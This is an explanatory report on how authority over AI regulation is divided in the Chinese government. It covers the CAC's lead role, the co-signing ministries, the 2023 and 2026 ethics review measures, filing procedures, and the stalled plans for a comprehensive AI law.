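# The Cyberspace Administration of China and the division of authority over AI in the Chinese government

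## What is the Cyberspace Administration of China, and who makes AI rules with it?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is China's internet and data regulator. It polices online content, enforces the rules on data security and personal information, and has led the writing of the country's binding rules on artificial intelligence. China has no general AI law, only shorter rules that each apply to one kind of service. So far they cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI, the labelling of AI-made content and AI companions. The CAC has issued the main ones jointly with other agencies. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, have signed all of them. Since 2023 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, has often signed too.

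The CAC also leads much of the enforcement. In a nationwide 2026 campaign against AI misuse, cyberspace authorities removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to People's Daily Online's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). They targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people and content that harms minors.

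### One office with two names

The CAC holds authority from both the state and the Communist Party. On the state side, the State Council (China's cabinet, headed by the premier) put it in charge of managing internet content in August 2014. The order, available in English as DigiChina's *Notice Concerning Empowering the Cyberspace Administration of China* (2014), went to every ministry and provincial government. On the Party side, the leadership created a leading group for cybersecurity the same year and upgraded it in March 2018 to a full commission, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The CAC is that commission's office, so the same officials prepare the commission's business and, under their state name, sign regulations that bind companies.

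The Party favours this kind of overlap. The 2018 reform plan, published in full by Xinhua as *中共中央印发《深化党和国家机构改革方案》* (2018), called for Party and state bodies with similar duties to merge or share offices. The think tank CSIS, in its introduction to the *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies* (2018), describes the outcome as a significant shift of authority from the State Council to the Party. The CAC also gained technical staff in 2018, when the national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, moved to it from MIIT, according to the US-China Business Council (2021).

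Xi Jinping used to chair the commission. *Xi Jinping’s chief of staff is China’s new internet tsar, sources say*, a March 2024 article in the South China Morning Post, cites three official sources who said he had handed the post to Cai Qi, his chief of staff and the fifth-ranking member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making body. Cai still answers to Xi. The Party had not announced the change when the article appeared, and the date given for it, the first half of 2023, comes from only one of the sources, an unnamed official. There is more evidence for the change itself. Cai was the most senior official at a meeting of commission members in July 2023, and Matt Sheehan's 2026 guide to the Chinese AI bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, also names him as chair.

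This gives the CAC a short path to the top leadership and helps explain its priorities. One of the newspaper's sources said the commission mostly works on spreading the Party's messages online. Sheehan traces the early AI rules to "content security", the worry that algorithms and chatbots would disrupt existing controls on speech. He writes that over roughly the past two years, the CAC and the bodies under it have also taken on other risks, including psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI.

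### Where AI rules rank in Chinese law

Chinese legal instruments form a ladder, and a lower one may not contradict a higher one.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Example that bears on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law, Personal Information Protection Law |
| State Council regulation | The State Council | Regulations on the protection of minors online |
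| Departmental rule | One or more ministries or agencies | The 2023 measures on generative AI |
| Standard | Standards bodies, such as the cybersecurity committee TC260, which the CAC oversees | Basic security requirements for generative AI services |

The main AI rules are all at the third level. Three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, describe the whole system as departmental rules and lesser official documents that regulators have issued within the framework of the three laws in the table's first row. Ding (2025), in *China's regulation of artificial intelligence*, also treats those laws as the legal support for AI regulation in the absence of a law aimed directly at AI.

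The practical effects of this rank are clearest in the penalties. For most violations, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), the rule on recommendation algorithms, requires regulators to apply the punishment set by a law or State Council regulation, if there is one. If there isn't, they may use the rule's own sanctions: a warning, public criticism, an order to correct the problem and, if the company refuses or the case is serious, a suspension of information updates with a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The highest fine in the 2026 rule on AI companions is 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000), which would hardly trouble a large technology company, so the power to shut down a service is a much bigger threat.

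In exchange, ministries can make rules faster, because a departmental rule doesn't need a vote in the legislature. Standards are even quicker to issue. Most are officially voluntary, but the CAC relies on them when it tests models before release, so developers have good reason to follow them.

### What the State Council does itself

The State Council's own AI documents are mostly development plans. In 2017 it issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aims to make China a global centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan, issued in August 2025, promotes the use of AI in six areas, which the law firm Morrison Foerster lists as science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and international cooperation. The plan's most concrete target, which Ding reports, is for new-generation smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration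 rate above 90 per cent by 2030. Such plans guide officials and direct money, but they do not create duties that a regulator could enforce against a company. The NDRC is responsible for carrying out AI Plus.

The State Council also ranks above most of the agencies that write the rules. NPC Observer's *State Council Organizational Chart* (2023) lists the NDRC, MIIT and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) among the council's constituent departments. Each year the council draws up a legislative work plan of the laws and regulations it intends to work on. Sheehan thinks the bodies above the ministries matter for political direction and approval but seldom deal with the details of regulatory requirements.

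It is harder to tell how much of that direction comes from the cabinet and how much from the Party. The official explanation of the 2023 generative AI measures, in the Fushun government's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, lists Xi's instructions and the Party leadership's decisions first among the reasons for the rule. It cites a Politburo meeting where Xi called for attention both to developing general-purpose AI and to preventing its risks. The order that brought the measures into force records no State Council decision.

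### A joint rule at work: the 2023 generative AI measures

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. According to the opening order of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), an internal CAC meeting adopted the final text on 23 May, and six other agencies "agreed" to it. The heads of all seven signed it on 10 July, and it took effect on 15 August. This difference in wording, between adopting and agreeing, suggests that the CAC controlled the drafting throughout.

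The seven signatories were the CAC, the NDRC, the Ministry of Education, MOST, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the National Radio and Television Administration.

The measures specify very little about which of them does what. Article 16 lists eight kinds of department (the seven above plus the press and publication authorities, which did not sign) and requires each to strengthen its management of generative AI "according to its own duties". The articles on inspections and penalties refer only to "relevant competent departments". If an AI tutor leaked its pupils' personal details, the CAC could act because of the data, the education authorities because of the teaching, and the police if there was a crime, but the measures do not establish who would act first. They assign only one enforcement task to the CAC by name. Under Article 20, when a service from abroad breaks the rules, the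 CAC is to notify the relevant institutions so that they take technical measures against it.

Filing, the registration of an algorithm or AI service with the authorities, is much clearer. Article 17 applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, a category that covers chat rooms, short videos and other channels through which the public can express itself. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the procedure in the 2021 algorithm rule, which runs entirely through the CAC:

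1. Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider enters its name, the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment report in an online system.
2. The national or provincial cyberspace office has thirty working days to register a complete file, issue a number and publish the entry.
3. The provider displays the number on its website or app.

Under this procedure a company could launch first and file afterwards, but practice is stricter for large models. Ding describes a separate filing that providers must complete before launch. By Ding's account, they submit documents through the local cyberspace office, and the provincial and central offices then review them and run technical tests. Angela Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the advance security assessment a licensing requirement. If that is right, the body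 that controls filing also controls entry to the market, regardless of which agencies signed the rules.

More agencies can enforce the rules after a service launches. Inspectors from any competent department may ask a provider to explain where its training data came from, how much there is, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. They punish violations under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law or the Science and Technology Progress Law. If those laws don't cover a violation, they may warn, criticise, order corrections and finally suspend the service, but the measures do not themselves provide for fines.

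### Who signs, before and after 2023

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), on deepfakes and similar "deep synthesis" services, had the fewest signatories. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a full translation of the 2026 rule on "human-like interaction services", which covers AI companions and other products that offer continuing emotional interaction.

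| Rule | Signatories, in the order given |
|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms (December 2021) | CAC, MIIT, Public Security, Market Regulation |
| Deep synthesis (November 2022) | CAC, MIIT, Public Security |
| Generative AI (July 2023) | CAC, NDRC, Education, MOST, MIIT, Public Security, Radio and Television |
| Labelling of AI-generated content (2025) | CAC, MIIT, Public Security, Radio and Television |
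| Human-like interaction (April 2026) | CAC, NDRC, MIIT, Public Security, Market Regulation |

The 2021 and 2026 rules have nearly the same signatories, and the NDRC is the only addition. Both also contain a clause, absent from the generative AI measures, that makes the CAC responsible for overall planning and coordination of supervision while the other departments act within their own duties. The CAC is listed first among the signatories, and this clause also puts it first in law.

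The 2026 rule sets out more of the procedure. A provider must send a security assessment to the provincial cyberspace office when it launches such a service, and again when it reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users. The provincial office shares the report with other departments, reviews reports every year and may inspect a provider on site. The CAC, the NDRC, MIIT and the police can all summon a company's head for a formal talk. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes enforcement as similarly shared, but the Chinese text lists the NDRC among the bodies that punish violations under existing laws and not among those that impose the rule's own sanctions. The second list ends with "and other departments", so the omission may mean little, though it fits an agency whose main work is planning.

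### The NDRC as unannounced coordinator

Sheehan traces the NDRC's role in signing rules on chatbots, unusual for an economic planner, to the arrival of ChatGPT. It exposed an alarming gap with the United States and, shortly after the 2020–2022 crackdown on technology companies, led the leadership to reconsider the balance between controlling those companies and encouraging them. As part of that review, the leaders apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Until then, the NDRC had dealt with AI mainly through computing infrastructure.

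They never made the role formal or public. Sheehan has heard that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs leads a cross-government working group, but he could not confirm it, and he considers both the mechanism and its effectiveness unclear. He points to the NDRC's place since mid-2023 as the second signatory on key regulations. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because protocol alone would put the NDRC second whenever it signed behind the CAC. The official list of State Council departments places it ahead of education, science and industry, and the ministries that signed in 2023 follow the same order.

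It is more telling that the NDRC signs at all, since it had no part in the 2021 and 2022 rules, though it did not sign the 2025 labelling measures either. Its other roles are better evidence of its influence. It leads the implementation of AI Plus, and people told Sheehan that it also oversees the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's rough counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. Sheehan's account is plausible, but it relies heavily on what insiders have told one well-connected analyst, and in the published rules the CAC is the coordinator.

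### Data: what the CAC lost and what it kept

The NDRC also gained influence over data through the March 2023 government reorganisation, which State Councillor Xiao Jie presented to the legislature in *关于国务院机构改革方案的说明* (肖, 2023). Data management was one of the reorganisation's priorities, and the reform created the National Data Administration (NDA) under the NDRC to put data to economic use. The NDA took over several responsibilities from the CAC, including drafting plans for "Digital China", coordinating smart cities and digital public services, and getting government departments and industries to share and use major information resources. According to Sheehan, the CAC had led on data but concentrated on regulating it, while the NDA was meant to promote its use. The NDA's first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan suggests may have been a political compromise.

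The CAC kept data security and the protection of personal information, and with them the parts of data policy that carry penalties.

The CAC and the NDA both have a role in training data for AI models. Article 6 of the generative AI measures calls for shared platforms of public training data and for the orderly opening of government data, which is close to the NDA's mission. Article 7 requires developers to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and work to improve the data's accuracy and diversity. A 2025 national standard adds security requirements for training and fine-tuning data, and the 2026 companion rule requires training data to conform to "core socialist values". The NDA can thus help bring a dataset to market, but a developer who trains on it must still satisfy the CAC. The NDA has signed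 none of the five rules in the table above, and any influence it may have on them presumably reaches the CAC through the NDRC.

### Fragmentation or division of labour?

Ding writes that the generative AI measures "reflect the fragmentation" of supervision, since eight kinds of department can oversee the same services. The text supports him on inspections and penalties, where it gives several agencies the same powers without ranking the agencies. The history of reorganization also suggests fragmentation. When the Party upgraded its cyberspace leading group in 2018, DigiChina's *China’s Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization* described a chance to "clear bureaucratic thickets" and move stalled priorities forward. Five years later, the leadership was again moving data powers from one agency to another.

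The other reading is that the overlap is deliberate. Each ministry knows its own sector, the CAC coordinates, and the Party settles disputes the agencies cannot resolve themselves. Zhang gives this reading some support by arguing that China's AI legislation serves partly to coordinate officials, companies and local governments behind the industry's growth. If so, a long list of signatories is useful even when the text gives them no separate tasks, because each has publicly committed to the same policy.

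Companies file only with the cyberspace authorities, which suggests that control over filing is not fragmented. Supervision after launch looks more fragmented. Party leadership does not solve this problem, because the agencies report upwards along different lines. The CAC serves a commission under Cai Qi. Since 2023, MOST has housed the office of a science and technology commission under Ding Xuexiang. The NDRC has its closest ties to Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs the office of the Party's economic commission. These lines meet only at the very top, and a dispute over who may fine a chatbot company would rarely reach that level. The rules do not show whether such disputes are common. Better evidence would be cases in which two agencies gave one provider conflicting orders, or in which each waited for the other to act.

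## What do the industry and science ministries control, and who runs ethics review?

MIIT has co-signed all of the CAC's main AI rules, while MOST has co-signed only one. Outside those rules, MIIT promotes the use of AI in industry, and MOST plans and funds research. The two ministries share control of ethics review, in which a committee assesses a research or technology project before it begins. MOST led the general rules on ethics review in 2023, and MIIT led the AI version in 2026, which the CAC also signed.

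### MIIT: industry, standards and testing

Sheehan describes MIIT's role as "tech support". The ministry leads on industrial applications, broadly defined, and does much of the technical work behind the CAC's regulations. It works largely through subordinate bodies, the best known of which is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute. CAICT and the industry standards bodies write standards and test, evaluate and certify products. A developer may therefore deal with an MIIT institute over testing that a CAC rule requires.

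The CAC and MIIT share the work on standards. The CAC oversees the main committee for cybersecurity standards. The 2024 plan for AI industry standards lists four agencies, with MIIT first, followed by the CAC, the NDRC and the national standards agency. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the plan as *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*.

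MIIT's vice-minister Xin Guobin set out its current programme at a press conference in August 2026, reported by the newspaper *Chengdu Shangbao*. He said nearly 200 key AI standards were already out, and promised support for high-end training chips, humanoid robots, open-source projects and AI in manufacturing under the five-year plan to 2030. He also listed safety work: monitoring AI security risks, running a database of vulnerabilities in AI products, and research on deepfake detection and value alignment. MIIT thus both promotes the AI industry and helps supervise it. On 6 November 2026, the NPC Standing Committee voted to remove its minister, Li Lecheng. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) gives no reason for the removal.

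### MOST: research strategy and a Party office

MOST used to be more central to AI policy. According to Sheehan, it was probably the lead author of the State Council's 2017 AI plan and certainly led its implementation. Its expert committees then wrote ethical principles for AI. In September 2021, one committee published norms with six basic requirements and 18 more specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. The ministry presented the norms as guidance in its announcement.

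In 2023 the Party revived its Central Science and Technology Commission and placed the commission's general office in MOST, much as the CAC serves as the office of the cyberspace commission. Science minister Yin Hejun became the office's director. MOST gave up some peripheral duties, such as agricultural science, to concentrate on strategy, reform of the research system and "chokepoint" technologies, for which China depends on foreign suppliers. People in China told Sheehan that the ministry should now resemble the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. He doubts the parallel is exact, because MOST is more directly involved in allocating research money. He considers the ministry's influence on domestic AI regulation largely indirect.

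### The 2023 rules on ethics review

The Party and the State Council called for stronger governance of science ethics in March 2022. MOST then led the drafting of the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, a trial regulation for all fields of research. Ten bodies issued the Measures on 7 September 2023, and they took effect on 1 December. The issuing bodies were MOST, the Ministry of Education, MIIT, the Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs, the National Health Commission, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the Chinese Academy of Engineering, the China Association for Science and Technology, and the science commission of the Central Military Commission. The CAC and the NDRC were not among them. According to the covering notice, the Central Science and Technology Commission had agreed to the text.

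A project needs ethics review if it involves human participants (including their personal data) or laboratory animals, or if it may create ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Most AI projects would need review because they use personal data or may pose risks to public order.

Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies are responsible for their own ethics reviews. An organisation working in the life sciences, medicine, AI or a similar field must set up an ethics committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. Other organisations may set one up if they need it. A committee must have at least seven members, including experts in the relevant science, in ethics and in law, people of both sexes, and someone from outside the organisation.

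The project leader applies with a research plan, a risk assessment and a pledge to follow ethical rules. At least five committee members meet to consider the application, and two-thirds of those present must approve it. The committee normally has 30 days to decide. It then checks approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or stop them. Two members can handle a low-risk project under a simplified procedure.

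Riskier projects need a second review by outside experts. An annex lists seven types of research. Four belong to biology and medicine, such as work on human embryos and clinical trials of invasive brain implants. The other three bear on AI:

- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms, applications and systems able to mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness
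- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks

For these, the committee's approval is only preliminary. The organisation must apply to the provincial authority or the ministry in charge of its field, which appoints at least five experts from outside the committee. They examine whether the committee followed the rules and weighed the risks reasonably, and two-thirds must agree. The committee then makes its final decision in line with their opinion and checks the project at least every six months.

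### From the 2025 draft to the 2026 AI measures

MIIT published a draft of separate ethics measures for AI in August 2025, available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026).

The official Chinese text of the final version is document number 75 of 2026, issued on 20 March 2026. MIIT made it public on 2 April, according to GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments*, which translates the covering notice. CSET dates the final version to April 2026, the month of publication, and Sheehan dates it to 2025, which is probably the year of the draft. The measures took effect on issue, on 20 March, though *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) counts this from 2 April.

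The ten signatories, in order, were MIIT, the NDRC, the Ministry of Education, MOST, the Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs, the National Health Commission, the People's Bank of China, the CAC, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the China Association for Science and Technology. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* lists them in the same order. The draft had listed eleven bodies. The final version omits the culture ministry and the financial regulator and adds the education ministry.

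The CAC fell from second place in the draft to eighth in the final list, more likely because of protocol than a demotion. The draft used the CAC's Party name, as did the 2024 standards plan, where it also came second. The final list appears to use its state name, which would put it behind the State Council's constituent departments.

The changes to the content matter more.

| Subject | Draft, August 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
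|---|---|---|
| Who must have a committee | Organisations with the means to run one | Organisations that must have one under the 2023 measures |
| Risks the applicant must assess | Those from intended use, misuse and abuse | Those from expected use |
| Review criteria | No separate heading for privacy | Privacy added; human well-being moved to first place |
| Service centres | No ban on handling both reviews of one project | May not handle both reviews of one project |
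| Registration | A general science information platform | The national platform for science ethics, which MOST runs |
| Laws named for penalties | Science and Technology Progress Law | The same, plus the Cybersecurity, Data Security and Personal Information Protection Laws |

The change in the second row does loosen the requirements. The final text no longer explicitly requires applicants to assess misuse, although much of the harm from chatbots comes from people using them in ways their developers did not intend. A committee could still ask about misuse, because applicants must also submit a plan for preventing and controlling possible risks.

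Most of the procedure follows the 2023 measures, with deadlines added for appeals. A committee has 30 days to approve a project, send it back for revision or reject it. The applicant then has three working days to appeal and gets a new decision within seven working days if the grounds are good. The outside experts have 30 days for their review. In a public emergency, a review should take no more than 72 hours, or 36 hours for the first stage of a project that also needs expert review. The annex keeps the three AI categories from the 2023 list.

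The service centres are the main new institution. Provincial authorities and ministries may set them up within existing organisations to review projects for others, run expert reviews, train staff and give advice. A start-up without a committee can send its project to a centre, and a developer with no employer must do so. A centre may not conduct both the initial review and the expert review of the same project, because it would then be checking its own work.

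Neither the 2023 nor the 2026 measures set their own fines. Ministries issued both as notices, which rank below departmental rules and cannot create penalties. Violations of the AI measures fall under existing laws. The final text added three of these laws, which are also the legal basis for the CAC's own rules, so the CAC could punish some breaches of a system that MIIT runs.

### What MIIT's lead means for MOST

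| Power | 2023 measures, all fields | 2026 measures, AI |
|---|---|---|
| First signatory | MOST | MIIT |
| Listing the projects that need expert review | MOST | MIIT and MOST, with other departments |
| Interpreting the text | MOST | MIIT, with other departments |
| Guiding ethics supervision nationwide | MOST | MOST |
| Governing AI ethics | No separate provision | MIIT, with other departments |

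One could read this as ordinary specialisation, since the 2023 measures allow ministries to write more detailed versions for their own fields. In its explanation of the AI measures, MIIT calls the 2023 text their foundation. Wei Yiming, an industry expert quoted in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), describes the new measures as extending and refining the existing framework.

But the AI measures also apply to universities and hospitals, which are outside MIIT's usual field. MIIT now leads on AI ethics wherever AI is developed, taking over from MOST, which once ran the national AI plan. The change fits Sheehan's account of MOST moving from making rules towards advising the leadership. It is not publicly known whether MOST gave up the lead willingly.

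MOST still helps decide which AI projects need expert review, and it runs the platform where organisations register their committees and high-risk projects. Its 2023 measures cover matters that the AI measures do not. Under them, for example, the provincial science department investigates if a company itself is under suspicion and has no higher authority, as with most private firms. MOST also has a place in the Party's science commission, but this gives it more influence over strategy than over individual companies.

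MIIT's lead has also made the rules more supportive of companies. The AI measures have a chapter on "services and promotion", placed ahead of the duties, which encourages standards, auditing tools, training and help for small companies. The 2023 measures had no such chapter. This support could make compliance easier for firms that have never run an ethics committee. But MIIT, which is responsible for the industry's growth, also guides the reviews that can stop the industry's projects.

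MIIT is also running the early implementation. In May 2026 it announced a pilot programme in the provinces that host national pilot zones for AI industry, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The provinces are to refine their own review rules, help organisations set up committees, try out service centres and turn their experience into technical standards. In August, Xin said the ministry was organising ethics review work in several cities.

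The new national society for science ethics was founded at Fudan University in Shanghai on 27 November 2026. Its supervisor is the China Association for Science and Technology, according to Xinhua, so neither ministry supervises it. The society plans to work on ethical norms and standards, and the AI measures allow scientific societies to write detailed guidelines for their own fields.

### Example: a public chatbot

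Suppose a private company wants to build a chatbot for the general public that is capable of influencing opinion. It would go through two systems:

1. **Ethics application.** Before development begins, the project leader applies to the company's ethics committee or to a service centre. The application describes the algorithm, the data sources, the tests, the expected users and the risks.
2. **First ethics review.** The committee or centre decides within 30 days.
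3. **Expert review.** Because the chatbot is on the high-risk list, the company applies to the department its province has put in charge of AI ethics. The experts reply within 30 days, and the committee makes its final decision.
4. **Ethics registration.** The company registers the project on MOST's platform within 30 days of approval.
5. **Security assessment and model filing.** Before launch, the company completes the CAC's security assessment and its filing for large models.
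6. **Algorithm filing.** Shortly after launch, the company files the algorithm with the cyberspace authorities.
7. **Follow-up.** The ethics committee checks the project at least every six months, while the CAC and other departments may inspect the service.

CAC filing can replace only the third step, expert review. Article 26 of the AI measures allows a project to skip this step if it is already subject to registration, filing or official approval under the rules on deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms or generative AI, and that process covers ethical requirements. MIIT describes the exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies, and SESEC also reads it as a way to avoid duplication. The company's own committee must still review the project.

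It is less clear when the exemption applies. The CAC's 2021 algorithm rule requires providers to have an internal system for ethics review, so there is a good argument that filing covers ethics, but the AI measures do not specify which filings qualify or who decides. Ethics review also comes before development, while filing comes near or after launch, possibly many months later. If a company had to complete its filing first, the exemption would come too late to be useful, so the more sensible reading is that the project only needs to belong to a category that requires filing. Until the ministries confirm this, a cautious company would ask its provincial authority before skipping the expert review.

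Ethics approval cannot replace filing, because nothing in the measures exempts a company from the CAC's procedures. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* says that algorithm filing requires proof of ethics review, but the full text it translates contains no such requirement. The CAC could still ask for proof under its own procedures.

The two systems also cover slightly different products. The CAC requires filing from services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", as 解, 任 and 周 word it. The ethics list requires the ability both to mobilise opinion and to guide social consciousness. Read literally, the two tests mean that some services must file but do not need expert review. Conversely, if the company built the same chatbot only for internal experiments and never offered it to the public, the generative AI measures would not apply.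 The company would then have no CAC filing to rely on and would need both ethics reviews.

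## Why does China still have no comprehensive AI law?

A general AI law could settle overlaps such as the one between ethics review and CAC filing. The State Council put a draft law on its work plan in June 2023, but it has never scheduled the bill for submission to the NPC Standing Committee, the permanent body of the legislature. No official draft is public. *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a Caixin article published on 4 November, reported that China still had no national law specifically on AI.

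Officials have not explained the delay publicly in any detail. The most likely reason is that the CAC and the ministries can already regulate most AI services through their own rules, so the leadership can wait until it is more certain what a law should contain.

### From a ministry's draft to a vote

The State Council is responsible for about two-thirds of the 130 bills in the legislature's current five-year plan, which NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows the NPC, has translated in full. NPC committees, the Standing Committee's own leadership and a few other bodies submit the rest. A government bill normally goes through four stages:

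1. One or more ministries write a draft.
2. The State Council approves the draft and submits it to the NPC Standing Committee.
3. The Standing Committee reviews the bill, usually three times, and publishes it for comment along the way.
4. The Standing Committee votes, or sends a major bill to the full NPC for the vote, and the president signs the law.

The Party leadership approves the five-year plan. The Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2026 also commits it to reporting major questions in lawmaking to the Party's Central Committee.

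The Standing Committee and the State Council each publish a yearly work plan, and both plans distinguish scheduled bills from preparatory projects. NPC Observer (2024) describes preparatory projects as bills that will most likely pass eventually but have a lower priority and are unlikely to be reviewed that year. A bill's category does not guarantee when it will be reviewed. The Standing Committee scheduled a first review of a new finance law in 2025 and had to schedule it again in 2026. NPC Observer's *China’s National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023) mentions that the revision of the Counterespionage Law moved up from the preparatory list.

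In 2023, the State Council's preparatory list included the AI law, the National Development Planning Law and the Telecommunications Law. The State Council scheduled the planning law in 2025, with the NDRC as drafter, and the NPC passed it in March 2026 after three Standing Committee reviews. The Telecommunications Law was still a preparatory project that year.

### AI in the yearly plans

| Year | State Council plan | NPC Standing Committee plan |
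|---|---|---|
| 2023 | "Draft artificial intelligence law" (人工智能法草案), among 34 preparatory bills | No AI law among the ten new laws listed as preparatory projects |
| 2024 | A draft AI law again | Research on legislative projects on "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" |
| 2025 | No AI law among the 16 scheduled or 25 preparatory bills | Projects on "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" (人工智能健康发展), under preparatory projects |
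| 2026 | "Speed up comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", in the introduction; no AI law among the 14 scheduled or 28 preparatory bills | The same wording on AI as in 2025, again under preparatory projects |

The 2023 entry committed the State Council to preparing a bill but set no date. The list attached to the plan, the State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), names a drafter for each of the 17 scheduled bills but none for the preparatory bills. Some readers mistook the entry for a promise. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) incorrectly predicted that the bill would go to the Standing Committee that year, and the law firm Akin made the same incorrect prediction a year later in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024).

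The legislature was more cautious from the start. The Standing Committee's five-year plan of September 2023 listed 130 bills, but no AI law. The plan mentioned AI only in a clause that allows, but does not oblige, the committee to take up unlisted bills "at the appropriate time" if the Party's priorities require them. The plan itself is not binding.

The State Council dropped the AI law from its 2025 list of bills, which includes no explanation. The consultancy Trivium China wrote in *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder", which understates the change. The Standing Committee kept AI in its own 2025 plan. It asked "the parties concerned" to lose no time in researching and drafting AI legislation, and said it would schedule a review "as circumstances allow". The plan doesn't name those parties, and its wording allows the Standing Committee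 to delay the review.

Both 2026 plans came out on 11 May. The State Council's sentence on AI legislation is the strongest so far, because it calls for faster work and describes the legislation as "comprehensive". But it appears only in the introduction, and the lists of bills, available in English in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), do not include an AI law even among the preparatory projects. "Legislation" could also mean several laws, and in the same passage the State Council calls for separate rules on data, computing power, algorithms, supply chains and important uses of AI.

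In its 2026 plan, the Standing Committee repeated its 2025 wording on AI, but it moved other bills forward. Half of the 22 bills it had named as preparatory projects in 2025 were on its schedule for review by 2026. An AI bill could still be introduced without advance notice, since both plans leave room for projects that the Party leadership adds during the year.

### What officials said in 2026

Zhao Leji, who chairs the Standing Committee, presented its annual report to the NPC on 9 March (*Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*, Zhao, 2026). He listed the laws that the committee would enact or revise that year, then added that it would "strengthen research on legislation in artificial intelligence and other sectors". The previous year's report contained much the same promise, according to a March 2025 article in China Daily.

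Justice Minister He Rong told reporters during the same NPC session that the government would speed up its study of legislation on AI and other fields in 2026, according to a later Caixin report. On 27 May, Vice-Minister Wu Zeng went slightly further, promising faster work on "researching and advancing" comprehensive AI legislation, according to the state broadcaster CCTV.

The most recent statement came on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's high-technology department, told a press conference that China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation on AI. Wang said the legislation would provide the main framework for a system of AI laws and regulations, based on a review of the country's experience so far. As in the State Council's plan, the narrower rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses would continue alongside it.

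The term "foundational" is new and suggests a law that sets general principles and leaves the details to other rules. Such a law would fit China's approach in other fields, but Wang gave no title, contents or date. Over the year, the language moved from studying legislation to advancing it, while the bill's formal status stayed the same.

### Who is drafting the law?

None of these plans or statements names the body that leads the drafting. The State Council names drafters only for scheduled bills, and the AI law has never been one. The Standing Committee refers only to "the parties concerned".

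Three agencies are plausible candidates to lead the drafting of the law. The Ministry of Justice handles legislation for the State Council and sometimes leads the drafting, as it did with the Arbitration Law, and two of its leaders have spoken publicly about AI legislation. The NDRC made the latest announcement and appears to coordinate AI policy behind the scenes. The CAC has the most experience with AI rules. It is also listed first, before MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, among the drafters of a revised State Council regulation on internet services scheduled for 2026. Several agencies could be working on the text together, and a press conference is weak evidence of which one is leading the drafting.

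Legislators have not learned much more through official channels. NPC delegates regularly propose an AI law, and the committees that receive the proposals report on them each year. The reports for 2025 contained no meaningful update, according to Changhao Wei's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*.

### The case for narrow rules first

Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defends the current approach in an interview with the official newspaper Legal Daily, *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). He gives three reasons for starting with narrow rules:

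- **Speed.** Short rules on a single subject have let regulators respond quickly to specific problems, such as the misuse of facial recognition.
- **Varied uses.** AI is used so differently across industries that a law covering everything could end up as a set of vague principles. Rules for one field can be more precise.
- **Experience.** Court cases, local legislation and experiments can show lawmakers what works before they write a national law.

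The generative AI measures, in force about four months after their first draft, support him on speed.

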